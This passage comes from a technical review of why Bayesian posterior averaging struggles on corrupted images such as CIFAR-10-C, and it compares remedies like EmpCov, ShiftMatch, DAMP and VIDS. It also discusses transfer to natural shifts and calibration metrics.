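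A wider family of priors shows the same trade-off. These priors use the principal components of the training images but let the variance shrink by a fixed factor $\lambda$ from each component to the next. On MNIST-C, a fast decay helped with Gaussian noise and zigzag lines, while a slow decay helped with shifted digits and fog. The best $\lambda$ depends on which corruption appears at test time, so clean training images do not determine it.

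### ShiftMatch and a changed likelihood

Wang and Aitchison applied the idea behind EmpCov to the likelihood instead of the prior. Their method, ShiftMatch, corrects the signals inside the network so that their spatial correlations on test images match those on training images. Spatial correlations describe how strongly values at different positions in an image vary together.

A formula for matching covariances shows how such a correction acts. Let $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ be the covariance of a signal $h$ on the training images and $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ its covariance on a batch of test images, both centred on zero. A linear map that turns the second covariance into the first is

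$$\tilde h = \Sigma_{\text{train}}^{1/2}\, \Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\, h$$

On the training images the two covariances are equal and the map does nothing. The likelihood of the training data, and therefore the posterior, stays the same, so Wang and Aitchison could reuse the HMC samples that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had published.

Suppose a direction has variance 0.001 on the training images, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises it to 0.251. The covariance-matching map multiplies the signal along that direction by $\sqrt{0.001/0.251} \approx 0.063$, which cuts the noise from 0.5 to about 0.03. In a direction with a training variance of 4, the factor is 0.97 and the image hardly changes. The map therefore shrinks the input to the free weights, whereas EmpCov shrinks the weights themselves.

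Matching can also undo corruptions that EmpCov does not target. At severity 5, the contrast corruption keeps 15% of each pixel's difference from the average colour. The map would multiply those differences by about 6.7, restoring them except for detail lost to rounding. Blur weakens the fine patterns in an image, and the map would strengthen them again.

Wang and Aitchison report large gains on CIFAR-10-C with the HMC samples. They also report that ShiftMatch beats EmpCov on MNIST-C, and they describe ShiftMatch as perhaps the first Bayesian method "capable of convincingly outperforming plain deep ensembles".

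### Is it fair to use the test images?

Wang and Aitchison acknowledge that ShiftMatch uses information from a small batch of corrupted test images, while EmpCov does not. A plain ensemble doesn't use this information either, which matters for the comparison. The images have no labels, but a batch of them reveals a good deal about the corruption, such as how much noise there is and in which directions.

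The standard Bayesian model has no place for this information. Suppose an unlabelled test image $x^*$ arrives. Its label could be any of the ten classes, so its contribution to the posterior is a sum over all of them:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}, x^*) \propto p(w)\, p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) \sum_{k=1}^{10} p(y = k \mid x^*, w) = p(w)\, p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$$

An unlabelled image does not change the posterior over the weights, because the class probabilities add up to one for every setting of the weights. Zhou and Levine, in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, raise this as a difficulty for any Bayesian method that adapts to unlabelled test images. ShiftMatch avoids it by keeping the same posterior and changing how the network processes the image, but the prediction for one image then depends on the others in its batch. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had avoided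 batch normalisation in their HMC experiment because it creates the same dependence.

CIFAR-10-C is also unusually favourable to methods that use a batch. Each file holds one corruption type, with the severities in order, so consecutive images nearly always have the same damage. If instead half the images in a batch were clean and half had contrast corruption at severity 5, which cuts contrast to 15%, the average variance would be $(1 + 0.15^2)/2 \approx 0.51$ of the training value, and the map would multiply every image by about 1.4. The damaged images would end up with only 21% of their original contrast, and the clean ones with 140%. Wang and Aitchison tested batches that mix clean and corrupted images, which is closer to how a deployed system receives photographs.

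Ordinary networks with batch normalisation can use the same information. They store the mean and variance of their internal signals during training, and recomputing these values on the corrupted images improves accuracy without averaging over weights. On ImageNet-C, this step lowers the mean corruption error of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 62.2.

The fair comparison for HMC with ShiftMatch is therefore a deep ensemble with ShiftMatch. Wang and Aitchison applied the adjustment to HMC, single SGD networks and deep ensembles, and compared it with recomputed batch normalisation. The gains matter more than the final scores. Without the adjustment, HMC is about six points behind the ensemble of 50 networks, so it comes out ahead only if it gains about six points more than the ensemble does. If the free-weights explanation is right, HMC should gain more, because ensemble members already have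 free weights close to zero. Equal gains would mean that ShiftMatch improves accuracy on corrupted images in general, rather than correcting a specifically Bayesian weakness.

Whether it is fair for a method to use test images depends on the intended use. Izmailov and colleagues deliberately study robustness with no access to the test distribution, which is the right setting for a system that must classify a single photograph from an unknown source. ShiftMatch is a sensible choice when a batch is available, for example from a camera that sends thousands of images through the same foggy lens. Methods should be ranked separately for these two settings.

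### Flatter posteriors

Another group of remedies targets the sharp regions of the loss surface in which some posterior samples sit. In *Flat Posterior Does Matter For Bayesian Model Averaging*, Lim, Yeom and colleagues (2024) measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A large value means the loss curves steeply in at least one direction. They prove that the largest eigenvalue of the averaged Hessian is at most the mean of the samples' largest eigenvalues, so flat samples guarantee a flat average by this measure. For example, if two samples have largest eigenvalues of 10 and 30, the largest eigenvalue of their averaged Hessian is at most 20.

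Lim and colleagues found that variational inference, SWAG and a stochastic-gradient sampler all produced sharper solutions than an ordinary network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. Each step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the slope there, and uses it to update the original weights. Lim and colleagues' method, FP-BMA, extends this from a single network to a distribution over weights. It looks for the nearby distribution with the highest loss and uses the slope there to update the original distribution. "Nearby" means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

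On clean CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, FP-BMA raised the accuracy of variational inference from 82.6% to 85.3% and of the stochastic-gradient sampler from 84.8% to 87.0%. A single network reached 83.3% with SGD and 87.6% with SAM, although the SAM results varied by 3.1 points between runs. Much of the gain from flatness therefore does not require a posterior. Lim and colleagues also report improvements under distribution shift, but the clean results do not establish how FP-BMA would rank on CIFAR-10-C.

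Flatness may not fix the weakness to noise, because the training loss is already flat along the weight of an always-black pixel, and a search for flat regions would not rule out large values of that weight. FP-BMA also keeps a term that pulls the distribution towards the prior, and the training loss does not oppose that pull for such weights. A flatter posterior could help with other corruptions, where sharp samples may be at fault, but leave these weights as random as before.

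### Random weight changes in a single network

A remedy for corruption need not involve averaging at test time. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, proposed a training method called DAMP in 2024. They start from the fact that a change $\epsilon$ in a neuron's input has the same effect as a change in its weights:

$$w^\top(x + \epsilon) = \big(w \circ (1 + \epsilon/x)\big)^\top x$$

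The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. For example, if a pixel rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the neuron receives the same input as if the pixel had stayed at 0.5 and its weight had grown by 20%. Random changes to the weights during training can therefore simulate corruptions that nobody has specified.

At each training step, DAMP splits the batch into smaller groups. For each group, it multiplies every weight by a new random number drawn from a Gaussian centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, and computes the gradient of the loss at the changed weights. It then updates the original weights with the average gradient. Training takes about as long as ordinary SGD, and prediction takes one forward pass through one network.

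The identity fails where $x = 0$, because changing the weight on a black pixel can't reproduce the effect of the pixel turning grey. DAMP therefore doesn't train the network against the corruption that harms HMC most, but this training is unnecessary because weight decay already brings those weights close to zero.

Trinh and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided each method's error by that of ordinary SGD, so values below 1 mean fewer errors than SGD. They also trained ordinary networks with one corruption applied to half of every batch. The benchmark's protocol discourages this, but the results are a useful comparison.

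| Training | Gaussian noise | Pixelation | Defocus blur | Frosted-glass blur | Contrast | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DAMP | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| SGD with Gaussian noise | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| SGD with zoom blur | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.11 |

DAMP lowered the error on all 15 main corruption types. The published average of 0.85 includes the clean images, but the average over the 15 corruptions alone is 0.83. DAMP was strongest on blur, pixelation and contrast, and weaker on noise. EmpCov has the reverse pattern, so the two remedies probably address different problems.

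A cut of 17% is considerable for one network. In the experiment by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, an ensemble of 50 networks made 21% fewer errors on corrupted images than a single network, but in the severity-5 test by Zamyatin and colleagues, an ensemble made only 4% fewer. We can't tell from these figures which approach is better, because they come from different networks, severities and training recipes, and Trinh and colleagues did not include a deep ensemble. But they do show that an average should have to beat more than a plain SGD network before anyone credits the averaging for the improvement.

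Trinh and colleagues also compared DAMP with SAM and with ASAM, a variant of SAM that scales its changes to the size of each weight. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), DAMP beat SAM in most corruption tests, although SAM was more accurate on clean images. ASAM did better than both. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, DAMP's average error over nine sets of corrupted or otherwise difficult images was 74.2%, against 74.7% for ASAM. SAM and ASAM take twice as long to train as DAMP for the same number of epochs. Adding random numbers to the weights, instead of multiplying the weights by them as DAMP does, was only slightly better than SGD.

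### VIDS and corrupted images in the training set

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) presents a Bayesian method whose prior depends on the new image. The paper begins with a case similar to the always-black pixel, in which an input hardly varies in training, so the data cannot separate its weight from a constant. Slavutsky and Blei argue that the model should become less certain if that input takes an unfamiliar value.

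For classification, their prior gives each setting of the weights a density proportional to the product of the probabilities it assigns to every possible label, over the training inputs and the new input $x^*$:

$$p(w \mid x_{1:N}, x^*) \propto \prod_{x \,\in\, \{x_1, \dots, x_N,\, x^*\}} \;\prod_{k} p(y = k \mid x, w)$$

With two classes, weights that give the new input probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 contribute a factor of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Weights that give 0.95 and 0.05 contribute 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, about a fifth as much. The prior therefore favours weights that are unsure about the new input, while the training labels have the opposite effect through the likelihood.

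The method, VIDS (variational inference under distribution shifts), trains a network that produces a Gaussian approximation to the posterior for each new input. It treats only the final prediction layer as uncertain and keeps the earlier layers fixed after ordinary training. To prepare for shifts, it repeatedly draws small random subsets of the training data and treats each one as if it came from a new environment.

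The CIFAR-10-C tests covered defocus blur, frosted-glass blur and contrast. In each test, 10% of the 5,000 training images and 90% of the 5,000 test images were corrupted. VIDS had the highest accuracy in all three tests over ten repetitions. The comparison included SNGP, DUE and DUL, which raise a network's uncertainty for inputs unlike the training data, but it didn't include a MAP solution or deep ensemble.

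Training on 500 corrupted images can greatly improve accuracy on corrupted test images. In experiments by Trinh and colleagues, adding zoom blur to half of the training images cut errors by 63% on defocus blur, 29% on frosted-glass blur and 44% on contrast, without any training on those three types. Only a tenth of the training images in the VIDS comparison were corrupted, but they had the same type of corruption as the test images. The ranking of the methods is fair because they all used the same mixture, but their accuracies are not comparable with those of networks trained only on clean images.

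Slavutsky and Blei prove that, with enough random subsets, at least one will resemble the unknown test distribution, provided that the test images are of kinds that also occur in training. Corrupted training images help to meet this condition, but the number of subsets needed can be enormous. Each simulated test set in the CIFAR-10 experiment had 20 images. If 10% of the pool is corrupted, the chance that at least 90% of a random set of 20 is corrupted is about $1.6 \times 10^{-16}$, so a practical number of draws will almost never produce the shift in the actual test.

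VIDS offers little evidence on whether the posterior of a whole network can be repaired, because its early layers are trained in the ordinary way and so already avoid the harm from free first-layer weights.

### What the remedies imply

Accurate posterior averaging lowers accuracy on corrupted images under the independent Gaussian and Laplace priors that most experiments use. EmpCov, which changes the prior on one layer, removed much of this loss with the same sampler. The remaining losses, such as the one on contrast, still need an explanation.

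Supporters of Bayesian model averaging can take EmpCov as a sign that the principle is sound and the usual prior is bad, but EmpCov doesn't give averaging a clear advantage over deep ensembles. Without test images, averaging with EmpCov is about as accurate as a deep ensemble, which takes far less computation than HMC. If EmpCov uses test images, the fair comparison is with an ensemble that also uses them.

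DAMP is evidence against the view that corrupted accuracy simply follows clean accuracy, because it makes slightly more errors than SGD on clean images but considerably fewer on corrupted ones. This extra robustness comes from training, so it does not show that averaging can provide it.

An experiment to test these positions against each other would use one network architecture, one set of corrupted images and two priors, the ordinary Gaussian and EmpCov. For each prior it would measure the accuracy of a MAP solution, an ensemble of MAP solutions, individual HMC samples and the HMC average. Including the MAP solutions under both priors would help show whether a gain from EmpCov comes from better regularisation of the first layer, which would help any network. The experiment would make each measurement with and without ShiftMatch, and use a DAMP network as the strong single-network baseline.

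If the HMC average with EmpCov beat the ensemble trained with the same prior, at similar clean accuracy and without using test images, the ordinary prior would be the main cause of the harm. If individual HMC samples still did much worse than the MAP network, there would have to be another cause, such as unconstrained directions in deeper layers or sharp regions of the loss. Comparing the samples with their average would show how much of the lost accuracy averaging recovers.

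This test is practical because the network is small. Izmailov and colleagues needed about two hours on eight graphics processors for each CIFAR-10 chain, so three chains for each of the two priors would take about twelve hours. ShiftMatch needs no further sampling. Repeating the test on the 20-layer ResNet would take far longer, because the EmpCov prior changes the posterior and the published samples would no longer apply.

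## What a CIFAR-10-C result shows about reliability under other shifts

An experiment on a small CIFAR-10 network can show which prior or averaging method works best on synthetically corrupted 32-pixel photographs. People who deploy classifiers usually worry about other changes, such as a new camera, a new hospital scanner or a new group of users. The conclusions of *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, for instance, apply only to synthetic corruptions and perturbations, not to distribution shift in general. How well a CIFAR-10-C score predicts reliability under other shifts depends on the network, the kind of shift, the training images, and whether the user needs correct answers or reliable confidence estimates.

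### Larger, pretrained networks and natural shifts

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested largely the same methods on CIFAR-10-C and on six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts arose in real use. Results on one task, estimating an area's wealth from satellite images, were too noisy to tell the methods apart. The other five are classification tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network for each.

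| Task | Prediction | What changes at test time | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | one of 182 animal species in a camera-trap photograph | new camera locations | ResNet-50 |
| FMoW | one of 62 building or land-use types in a satellite image | different years | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | one of 1,139 genetic treatments, from an image of cells | new experimental batches | ResNet-50 |
| CivilComments | whether an online comment is toxic | focus on the demographic group with the worst results | DistilBERT |
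| Amazon | the star rating of a product review | new reviewers | DistilBERT |

DistilBERT is a small transformer for text. The metric also differs by task. iWildCam uses macro F1, which penalizes both missed and false identifications and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. FMoW uses accuracy in the worst region, CivilComments uses accuracy in the worst group, Amazon uses accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, and RxRx1 uses ordinary accuracy.

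The CIFAR-10-C experiment used a 20-layer ResNet trained from scratch. Its published table has one panel each for clean images and corruption severities 1, 3 and 5. The first column of numbers below comes from the severity-5 panel. All scores are in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 | CivilComments | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 68.9 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 8.3 | 42.0 | 45.3 |
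| Deep ensemble | 73.3 | 31.2 | 34.2 | 12.2 | 41.9 | 45.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 62.9 | 27.4 | 30.7 | 8.3 | 32.6 | 44.7 |
| SWAG | 69.6 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 8.6 | 44.8 | 43.6 |
| MultiSWAG | 72.8 | 33.7 | 33.8 | 12.6 | 42.9 | 44.3 |
| Variational inference | 58.4 | 28.2 | 30.6 | 3.8 | 53.7 | 52.7 |

The CIFAR-10-C ranking carries over fairly well to the other image tasks. Its Spearman rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones) is 0.94 with the FMoW ranking, 0.93 with RxRx1 and 0.77 with iWildCam. Most of this agreement arises because averages over several training runs beat everything else. The other four methods are within 0.4 points of each other on FMoW, with confidence intervals of about ±0.8 points, so their order there is uncertain.

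The CIFAR-10-C ranking of methods does not hold on text. The correlation is −0.26 for CivilComments and −0.41 for Amazon. Deep ensembles do no better than a single network, and variational inference, the worst method on CIFAR-10-C, beats the single network by 11.7 points on CivilComments and 7.4 on Amazon.

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that ensembles fail on text because all members start from the same pretrained weights and end in the same low-loss region. That can't be the whole explanation, since their image ensembles also started from shared pretrained weights and still gained. To test the success of variational inference on CivilComments, they weakened the single network's weight decay. This made the single network more accurate, but variational inference was still more accurate.

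The variational results are not fully comparable across tasks, because the method covers the whole network on CIFAR-10 but only the last layer on the fine-tuning tasks. But even the last-layer version was the best method on text and had less than half the single network's accuracy on RxRx1, so its rank depends strongly on the task.

Higher clean accuracy also accounts for much of these gains. On Amazon, variational inference gained 8.3 points for reviewers like those in the training data and 7.4 points for new reviewers, so it seems to fine-tune that model better without making it more robust. Similarly, the RxRx1 ensemble raised accuracy by 49% on familiar batches (10.5% to 15.6%) and by 47% on new ones.

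The controlled experiments on posterior sampling also used smaller and less accurate networks than those people now use. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (2025) fine-tunes a vision transformer, pretrained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet, to 98.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 90% for the HMC average. *NEO* (2025) tests vision transformers with 22 to 307 million weights on CIFAR-10-C. Neither paper samples a posterior, and HMC would take far more computation on such networks than on the 20-layer ResNet. The evidence for HMC's weakness on corrupted images therefore comes from small networks trained from scratch. Pretraining might constrain many of the weights that CIFAR-10 alone leaves free, but that is untested.

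### Whether gains on synthetic corruptions predict gains on natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. Their 204 models included 86 trained or designed to be robust and 30 trained on much more data than usual. For these two groups, they computed effective robustness (accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts) on a set of image corruptions and on ImageNetV2, the newly collected test set. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so robustness to corruptions explains only about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation between robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

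The gains also differ greatly in size. On ImageNet-C, the best model was 14.2 points above the curve for ordinary models. On ImageNetV2, the largest gain Taori and colleagues list among models more accurate than a ResNet-50 is 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000.

Results on brightness and Gaussian blur correlated more strongly with results on the newly collected datasets than the average over corruptions did. But models trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. Accuracy on blurred images may therefore be a useful sign of general robustness, even though training to improve it does little for natural photographs.

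More varied training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help consistently. A ResNeXt trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google dataset was 0.23 points below the curve. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model pretrained on a large dataset gives substantially better robustness to shift than training from scratch.

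However, training on artificially altered images can help with a natural shift, meaning one that wasn't made by altering pixels. Combining two synthetic augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The weak average correlation doesn't rule out a strong relation for a particular pair of synthetic and natural shifts.

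No study seems to have correlated gains on CIFAR-10-C with gains on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected counterpart of the CIFAR-10 test set. Indirect evidence suggests that a model can gain on one without gaining on the other. Among the ordinary models that Miller and colleagues tested, clean accuracy explains over 99% of the variation in CIFAR-10.1 accuracy, which leaves little for corruption robustness to explain. If posterior averages behave like ordinary models, which they may not, HMC should be among the best of its peers on CIFAR-10.1 and among the worst on CIFAR-10-C.

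Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found something close to this reversal. Their HMC average was less accurate than the MAP network on most CIFAR-10-C corruptions but more accurate on the STL-10 photographs. This fits the free-weights explanation, since undamaged photographs should rarely contain the pixel patterns that disturb posterior samples. CIFAR-10-C results could therefore lead a user who expects new photographs from a similar source to reject a good method, while STL-10 results could mislead a user who expects sensor noise.

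### Likeness between augmentation and test corruptions

The benchmark's protocol discourages training on the test corruptions, so researchers usually remove those exact transformations from their augmentation. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this isn't enough. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on images made by overlaying several transformed copies of a picture, then tested them on motion blur. None of the training transformations was a blur, but an overlay of slightly shifted copies looks like one. Networks trained with geometric transformations did much better than the baseline, while colour transformations gave no gain.

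To measure likeness, they represented each transformation $t$ by its average effect on the last hidden layer of a trained network:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of hidden-layer values for image $x$. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption $c$ is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest of many sampled augmentations $\mathbb{A}$:

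$$d = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

They took the minimum rather than the average because a network needs only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 main CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the distance from augmentation to corruption was above 0.6, so augmentations closer to a corruption tended to give fewer errors on it. Brightness was an exception. Some similarities were unexpected. For example, adding noise in square patches resembles frosted-glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels.

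If a method scores well partly because its training images resemble the benchmark's corruptions, its score should fall on unfamiliar ones. To build CIFAR-10-C-bar, the researchers created 30 new corruption types and kept the ten least similar to those in the original benchmark. They set the strengths so that an ordinary network makes about as many errors as on the original. The table shows a WideResNet-40-2's error rates on both benchmarks and the share of each method's improvement over the baseline that remains on the new one.

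| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-10-C-bar | Improvement that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation (baseline) | 27.0 | 27.1 | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 80% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 33% |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 70% |

AutoAugment uses combinations of transformations that an automatic search selected for clean accuracy, Patch Gaussian adds noise in square patches, and AugMix blends several chains of common transformations. Patch Gaussian is more accurate than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C but less accurate on the new benchmark. On one of the ten new corruptions, Patch Gaussian had an error rate of 59.5%, compared with 42.9% for the baseline.

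The choice of corruptions can decide whether a method seems to work. Without two of the ten corruption types in the ImageNet version of the new benchmark, AutoAugment would have 57.3% error and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the baseline. Five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation did not do consistently worse on the new ImageNet corruptions, so the new set isn't simply harder.

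Results for transformers are similar. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), networks fine-tuned on blurred images classified new blurred images more accurately, and stronger blur in training gave larger gains. The same held for noise. This is evidence that the networks learned a particular distortion. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* cites earlier findings that such training does not generalise to unseen corruptions.

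Any claim about the best CIFAR-10-C result has to state the training data used. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) combines synthetic training images, style transfer (redrawing a picture in the style of another) and TrivialAugment, a simple random augmentation. It compares its results with those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, for the 15 main corruption types, and also tests on CIFAR-10-C-bar.

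Methods trained only on clean images tend to score lower on CIFAR-10-C. The redesigned ResNet-18 in *ODF-Net* (November 2026) reaches about 76% accuracy after 40 epochs on clean images, while the 2021 AugMix network, trained on augmented images, reached 88.9%. The two networks also differ in architecture and training length, but the 13-point gap suggests that the choice of training images matters a lot.

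Comparisons between studies of Bayesian model averaging are unreliable when the studies use different training images, because data augmentation can reduce errors more than averaging does. AugMix cut the baseline's errors by 59%, whereas the ensemble of 50 networks in the experiment by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues made 21% fewer errors than a single network. A Bayesian average trained with stronger augmentation than the method it is compared with could easily be more accurate for that reason alone. Testing HMC samples on CIFAR-10-C-bar would take little compute and would show whether their weakness is general or specific to the original corruption types.

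### Accuracy and trustworthy confidence

A model can be wrong often and still be useful if its confidence warns the user. The usual measure of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

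Suppose 600 predictions have 95% confidence and 90% of them are right, and 400 have 60% confidence and 50% are right. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$. The score depends on the choice of bins, and a useless model can get a perfect one. A model that gives every CIFAR-10 class a probability of 10% has an ECE of zero because it is right 10% of the time.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does not have that loophole. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the true class. It rewards both accuracy and calibrated confidence, but a few images whose true class gets a very low probability can dominate it. An image adds 0.11 to the sum if $p$ is 0.9 and 4.6 if $p$ is 0.01.

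Ovadia and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration on their 80 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. The lower quartile of expected calibration error (ECE) represents the mildly affected test sets, and the upper quartile the badly affected ones.

| Method | ECE, 25th percentile | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile | NLL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 1.120 |
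| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.871 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.653 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.771 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.823 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single constant to clean images, has lower calibration error than the ensemble at the 25th percentile, but its error is 64% larger than the ensemble's at the 75th.

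A simplified case with two classes shows why. Suppose a network is 95% confident on clean images and right 90% of the time. Dividing its scores by 1.34 lowers its confidence to 90%, which closes the gap. On corrupted images, its accuracy falls to 60%, but its confidence before the division falls only to 85%, so the gap is now 25 points. The same division lowers that confidence to about 78%, which still leaves the network 18 points overconfident.

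Recalibration on familiar data can also make predictions worse. On an online advertising dataset with scrambled categories, Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave a worse median Brier score than no recalibration (0.391 against 0.385).

Averaging lowers confidence without using a constant, because the highest probability in the average is never larger than the mean of the members' highest probabilities. If one network gives "frog" 0.9 and another gives "deer" 0.9, their average gives each class at most 0.5. This helps when the members are overconfident, as they usually are on badly corrupted images, but it can make the averaged prediction underconfident when they are not.

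Seligmann and colleagues separated the two kinds of error with a signed version of ECE, which drops the absolute value. Negative values mean overconfidence and positive values mean underconfidence. These are their CIFAR-10-C results at severities 3 and 5:

| Method | Accuracy, severity 3 | Signed ECE | NLL | Accuracy, severity 5 | Signed ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 80.5 | −0.128 | 0.863 | 68.9 | −0.217 | 1.494 |
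| Deep ensemble | 83.8 | −0.027 | 0.518 | 73.3 | −0.075 | 0.937 |
| SWAG | 80.6 | +0.031 | 0.593 | 69.6 | −0.012 | 0.927 |
| MultiSWAG | 83.9 | +0.117 | 0.556 | 72.8 | +0.082 | 0.841 |
| Variational inference | 73.5 | −0.154 | 1.296 | 58.4 | −0.268 | 2.413 |
| HMC | 72.4 | +0.017 | 0.833 | 59.2 | −0.054 | 1.225 |

At severity 3, MultiSWAG is 3.3 points more accurate than SWAG, but its calibration error is almost four times as large. MultiSWAG is underconfident, which is safer than being overconfident. Its confidence is on average about 12 points below its accuracy, so someone who sends every image the model is unsure about to a human would send too many. MultiSWAG's NLL is still better than SWAG's, because NLL also improves with accuracy.

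MultiSWAG's underconfidence stays between 0.08 and 0.12 from clean images to severity 5, so one temperature chosen on clean images should remove much of it at every severity. The single network's overconfidence grows from 0.045 to 0.217 over the same range, so no one temperature can correct it at every severity.

HMC and the single network differ even more. At severity 5 the single network is 9.7 points more accurate, but HMC has a quarter of the calibration error and a better NLL. This comparison is rough because the HMC samples come from the earlier experiment, which trained without augmentation. The single network here is much more accurate on clean images than the one in that experiment (92.5% against 83.4%), probably because it trained with augmentation. In the earlier experiment, where both trained on the same images, HMC's NLL at severity 5 was slightly worse than the single network's.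 So accurate posterior sampling has not been shown to improve calibration under corruption either.

A model's accuracy can also improve on natural shifts while its confidence estimates get worse. On Amazon reviews from new reviewers, last-layer variational inference raised a single network's average accuracy from 65.5% to 69.5%, but worsened its ECE from 0.067 to 0.154 and its NLL from 0.815 to 0.898. Combining several such models lowered the NLL to 0.748, better than the original network's, but the ECE of 0.105 was still worse.

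The broadest recent evidence on natural shifts comes from *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which studied 420 models on eight tasks, including chest X-rays from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, and wildlife photographs from new places. Ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, regardless of which other calibration method was used. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of fine-tuned models were the best calibrated overall. The study supports deep ensembles, but it did not test Bayesian training methods such as posterior sampling.

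Roschewitz and colleagues also describe a CIFAR-10-C ranking that did not carry over to natural shifts. An energy-based method, which adjusts the temperature for each image and uses a small set of unrelated images during calibration, had achieved the best calibration results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. On natural shifts, this and other recent methods designed for calibration under shift were not necessarily much better than simpler ones. The simpler methods also became more robust when given the same unrelated images, so access to extra data mattered more than the calibration formula. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images, and for ensembles the unrelated images made this trade-off worse. Calibrating each ensemble member before averaging worked better than calibrating the average.

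A Bayesian method can face a similar trade-off. Lin, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification*, placed the prior on a network's predictions instead of its weights, so training penalises predictions that differ from the prior on a chosen set of images. This often improved log-likelihood on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with a small loss on clean ones. On CIFAR-100 it helped only at stronger corruption. On rotated handwritten digits it improved log-likelihood but left the error rate unchanged, and the gain grew when the chosen set included digits turned by 90 degrees. That extra gain depends on knowing what kind of shift to expect, much as gains from augmentation depend on how closely the augmentations resemble the test corruptions.

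CIFAR-10-C also contains no objects outside its ten classes. Ovadia and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on pictures of house numbers, where a good model should spread its probability widely across the classes. Temperature scaling did this best, although it did worse than ensembles on strong corruptions. In their genomics test, which mixed ten familiar classes of bacteria with 60 unfamiliar ones, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

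### What a claim of reliability has to state

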